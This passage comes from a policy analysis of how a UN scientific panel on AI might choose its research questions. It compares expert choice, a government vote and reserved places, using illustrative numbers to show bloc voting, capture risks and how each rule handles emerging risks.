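- **Government vote.** Each government votes for 12 of the 80 topics, and the 12 with the most votes win.
- **Reserved places.** The experts rank the governments' questions by published criteria, much as IPBES does, and take the best eight. They fill the other four places themselves and publish a reason for every refusal.

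| Kind of topic | From governments | From experts | Expert choice | Government vote | Reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects already felt | 20 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Access to AI | 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Narrow questions | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Early warnings | 2 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Early warnings do badly in the vote because few governments vote for a risk they don't know about, even when it is on the ballot. Narrow questions fail because each has only a few supporters. Narrow questions do better with reserved places if the experts judge each one by how useful an answer would be to the government that sent it, regardless of how many others sent it. They would be lost again if the experts merged them into broad themes, as IPBES tends to do.

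Most governments will be disappointed under any of the rules. With reserved places, the panel answers eight of the 60 questions, so a government that sent one question of average quality every year would wait seven or eight years for an answer, compared with about 20 under expert choice. The reserved-places rule also requires the panel to explain 52 refusals to governments. At 100 words each, the volunteers would have to write 5,200 words, which is a real but manageable amount of extra work.

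### What thirty states can change

The vote needs a few more assumptions. Say that 120 governments take part, about as many as in the Assembly's vote on the UN AI Panel's members, by the count of the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Thirty of the 120 agree to vote for the same 12 topics. The other 90 cast 1,080 votes, spread like this:

| Number of topics | Votes each from the other 90 governments | Votes each if the bloc supports them |
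|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 80 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 33 | 15 | 45 |
| 35 | 3 | 33 |

If the 30 spread their votes as the others do, the topics in the top two rows win. If they coordinate, they can lift any topic above the six that have 30 votes, even one that hardly anyone else wants, but they cannot remove the six most popular topics. So a quarter of the voters can choose half the agenda, and could use their six places to ask about a rival's AI companies. A proportional voting system, which gives each group places according to its size, would leave the bloc with three.

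With reserved places, 30 copies of the same question count as one. A cleverer bloc would send 30 different questions that serve the same aim. If these made up half of the 60 questions and were as good as the rest, an honest ranking would give the bloc about four of the eight places. Limiting the places per subject would help, but limiting each government to one question wouldn't, since each member sent only one.

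Under expert choice, the bloc has no formal way to place a topic, but experts can form blocs too. If the panel decides by majority, 21 like-minded members can fill all 12 places. With reserved places they would fill only four directly, but they would also rank the governments' questions and could pick the eight closest to their own interests. The published reasons would make this easier to notice. A separate committee could do the ranking, but someone would have to appoint its members.

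### A new risk in the middle of the year

If AI systems start to fail in a way nobody predicted in June, after the agenda is settled, experts who choose their own questions can drop a topic or write a short brief at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has this freedom and used it for its September brief on the OpenAI incident. It also produced a brief on helping countries build their capacity to use AI, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists under 20 November. That topic was not among the briefs the Panel had named in July, but it matters greatly to developing countries. One finding is that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Experts who are free to choose can evidently take up governments' concerns as well as their own.

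If governments vote once a year, a risk that appears at a random date waits six months on average for the next ballot. It would then probably win the vote if it had caused an incident that made headlines, but probably not if only specialists understood it. Governments could hold an emergency vote, but they would first have to agree that there was an emergency.

With reserved places, the experts can leave one of their four places empty until the autumn. If no new risk appears, they fill it late and have less time for that topic. If two new risks appear, they have to drop a question, and the rules should specify in advance whether they may drop a government's. Otherwise the experts would be tempted to drop the question that interested them least, and the government that sent it would have good reason to complain.

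### Judging the three rules

The experts write the answers under all three rules, so credibility depends mostly on how readers see the choice of questions. Expert choice should satisfy most scientists, but Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the UN AI Panel suggests that this method loses credibility when nobody explains the selection. A vote is transparent, but a report without early warnings would look strange to anyone who follows the field, and good scientists may not volunteer to write it. Reserved places are the most credible option if the experts may also reword loaded questions.

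The vote produces the most relevant report for governments that share the common concerns, but it offers nothing to a government with an unusual problem. Reserved places cover more of the unusual problems and fewer of the common concerns. The difference may be smaller in practice, because studies of how officials use research suggest that contact with researchers and good timing matter more than who asked the question. Experts who choose their own topics can still meet with officials and time their reports well.

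Giving each state one vote has the simplest claim to legitimacy. That claim weakens when 73 of the 193 UN members don't take part, and states that lose the vote may not accept an agenda if one bloc chose half of it. Expert choice has the least legitimacy with the governments that wanted a formal link to the UN AI Panel and did not get one. With reserved places, each government gets either an answer to its question or a reason for the refusal. Some governments will dislike the reason they get, and the panel's opponents will be able to quote from 52 refusals a year.

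Governments can capture a vote more easily than the other rules, while a school of thought can most easily capture expert choice. Reserved places are open to both kinds of capture, but each group can control less of the list. A company that works through a friendly ministry could get a question onto the list under any of the rules, but it has the best chance with reserved places, where one well-written question can succeed without allies.

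### Which results depend on the numbers

The bloc's power depends heavily on turnout. If all 193 states voted and the other 163 spread their votes in the same proportions, the weakest winning topic would have 54 votes. The bloc could still get moderately supported topics chosen, since they would reach 57 votes, but not obscure ones, which would reach only 35. Obscure topics win only when fewer than 130 states vote. A bloc can also replace more topics when the other governments scatter their votes more widely.

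The number of questions matters just as much. Sixty is optimistic, given that only ten governments answered IPBES's 2022 call. If governments sent ten questions, reserving eight places would let in all but two, good or bad, and ranking would hardly matter. The eight places should therefore be a maximum, with any unused ones going back to the experts.

Expert choice produces five early warnings because the comparison assumes that early warnings make up most of the experts' own list. A panel with more economists and doctors would have a different list, and the gap between expert choice and reserved places would shrink. The number of reserved places, four, is also arbitrary. Two would be enough to keep early warnings on the agenda, but if the panel held one of them back for emergencies, only one would be left.

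Other results hold for almost any numbers. When every voter has as many votes as there are places, a minority that votes together can win more than its share of the places. Risks that governments have not heard of will lose a vote unless someone publicises them first. Whoever ranks the governments' questions has some influence over every place on the agenda, including the places reserved for governments.
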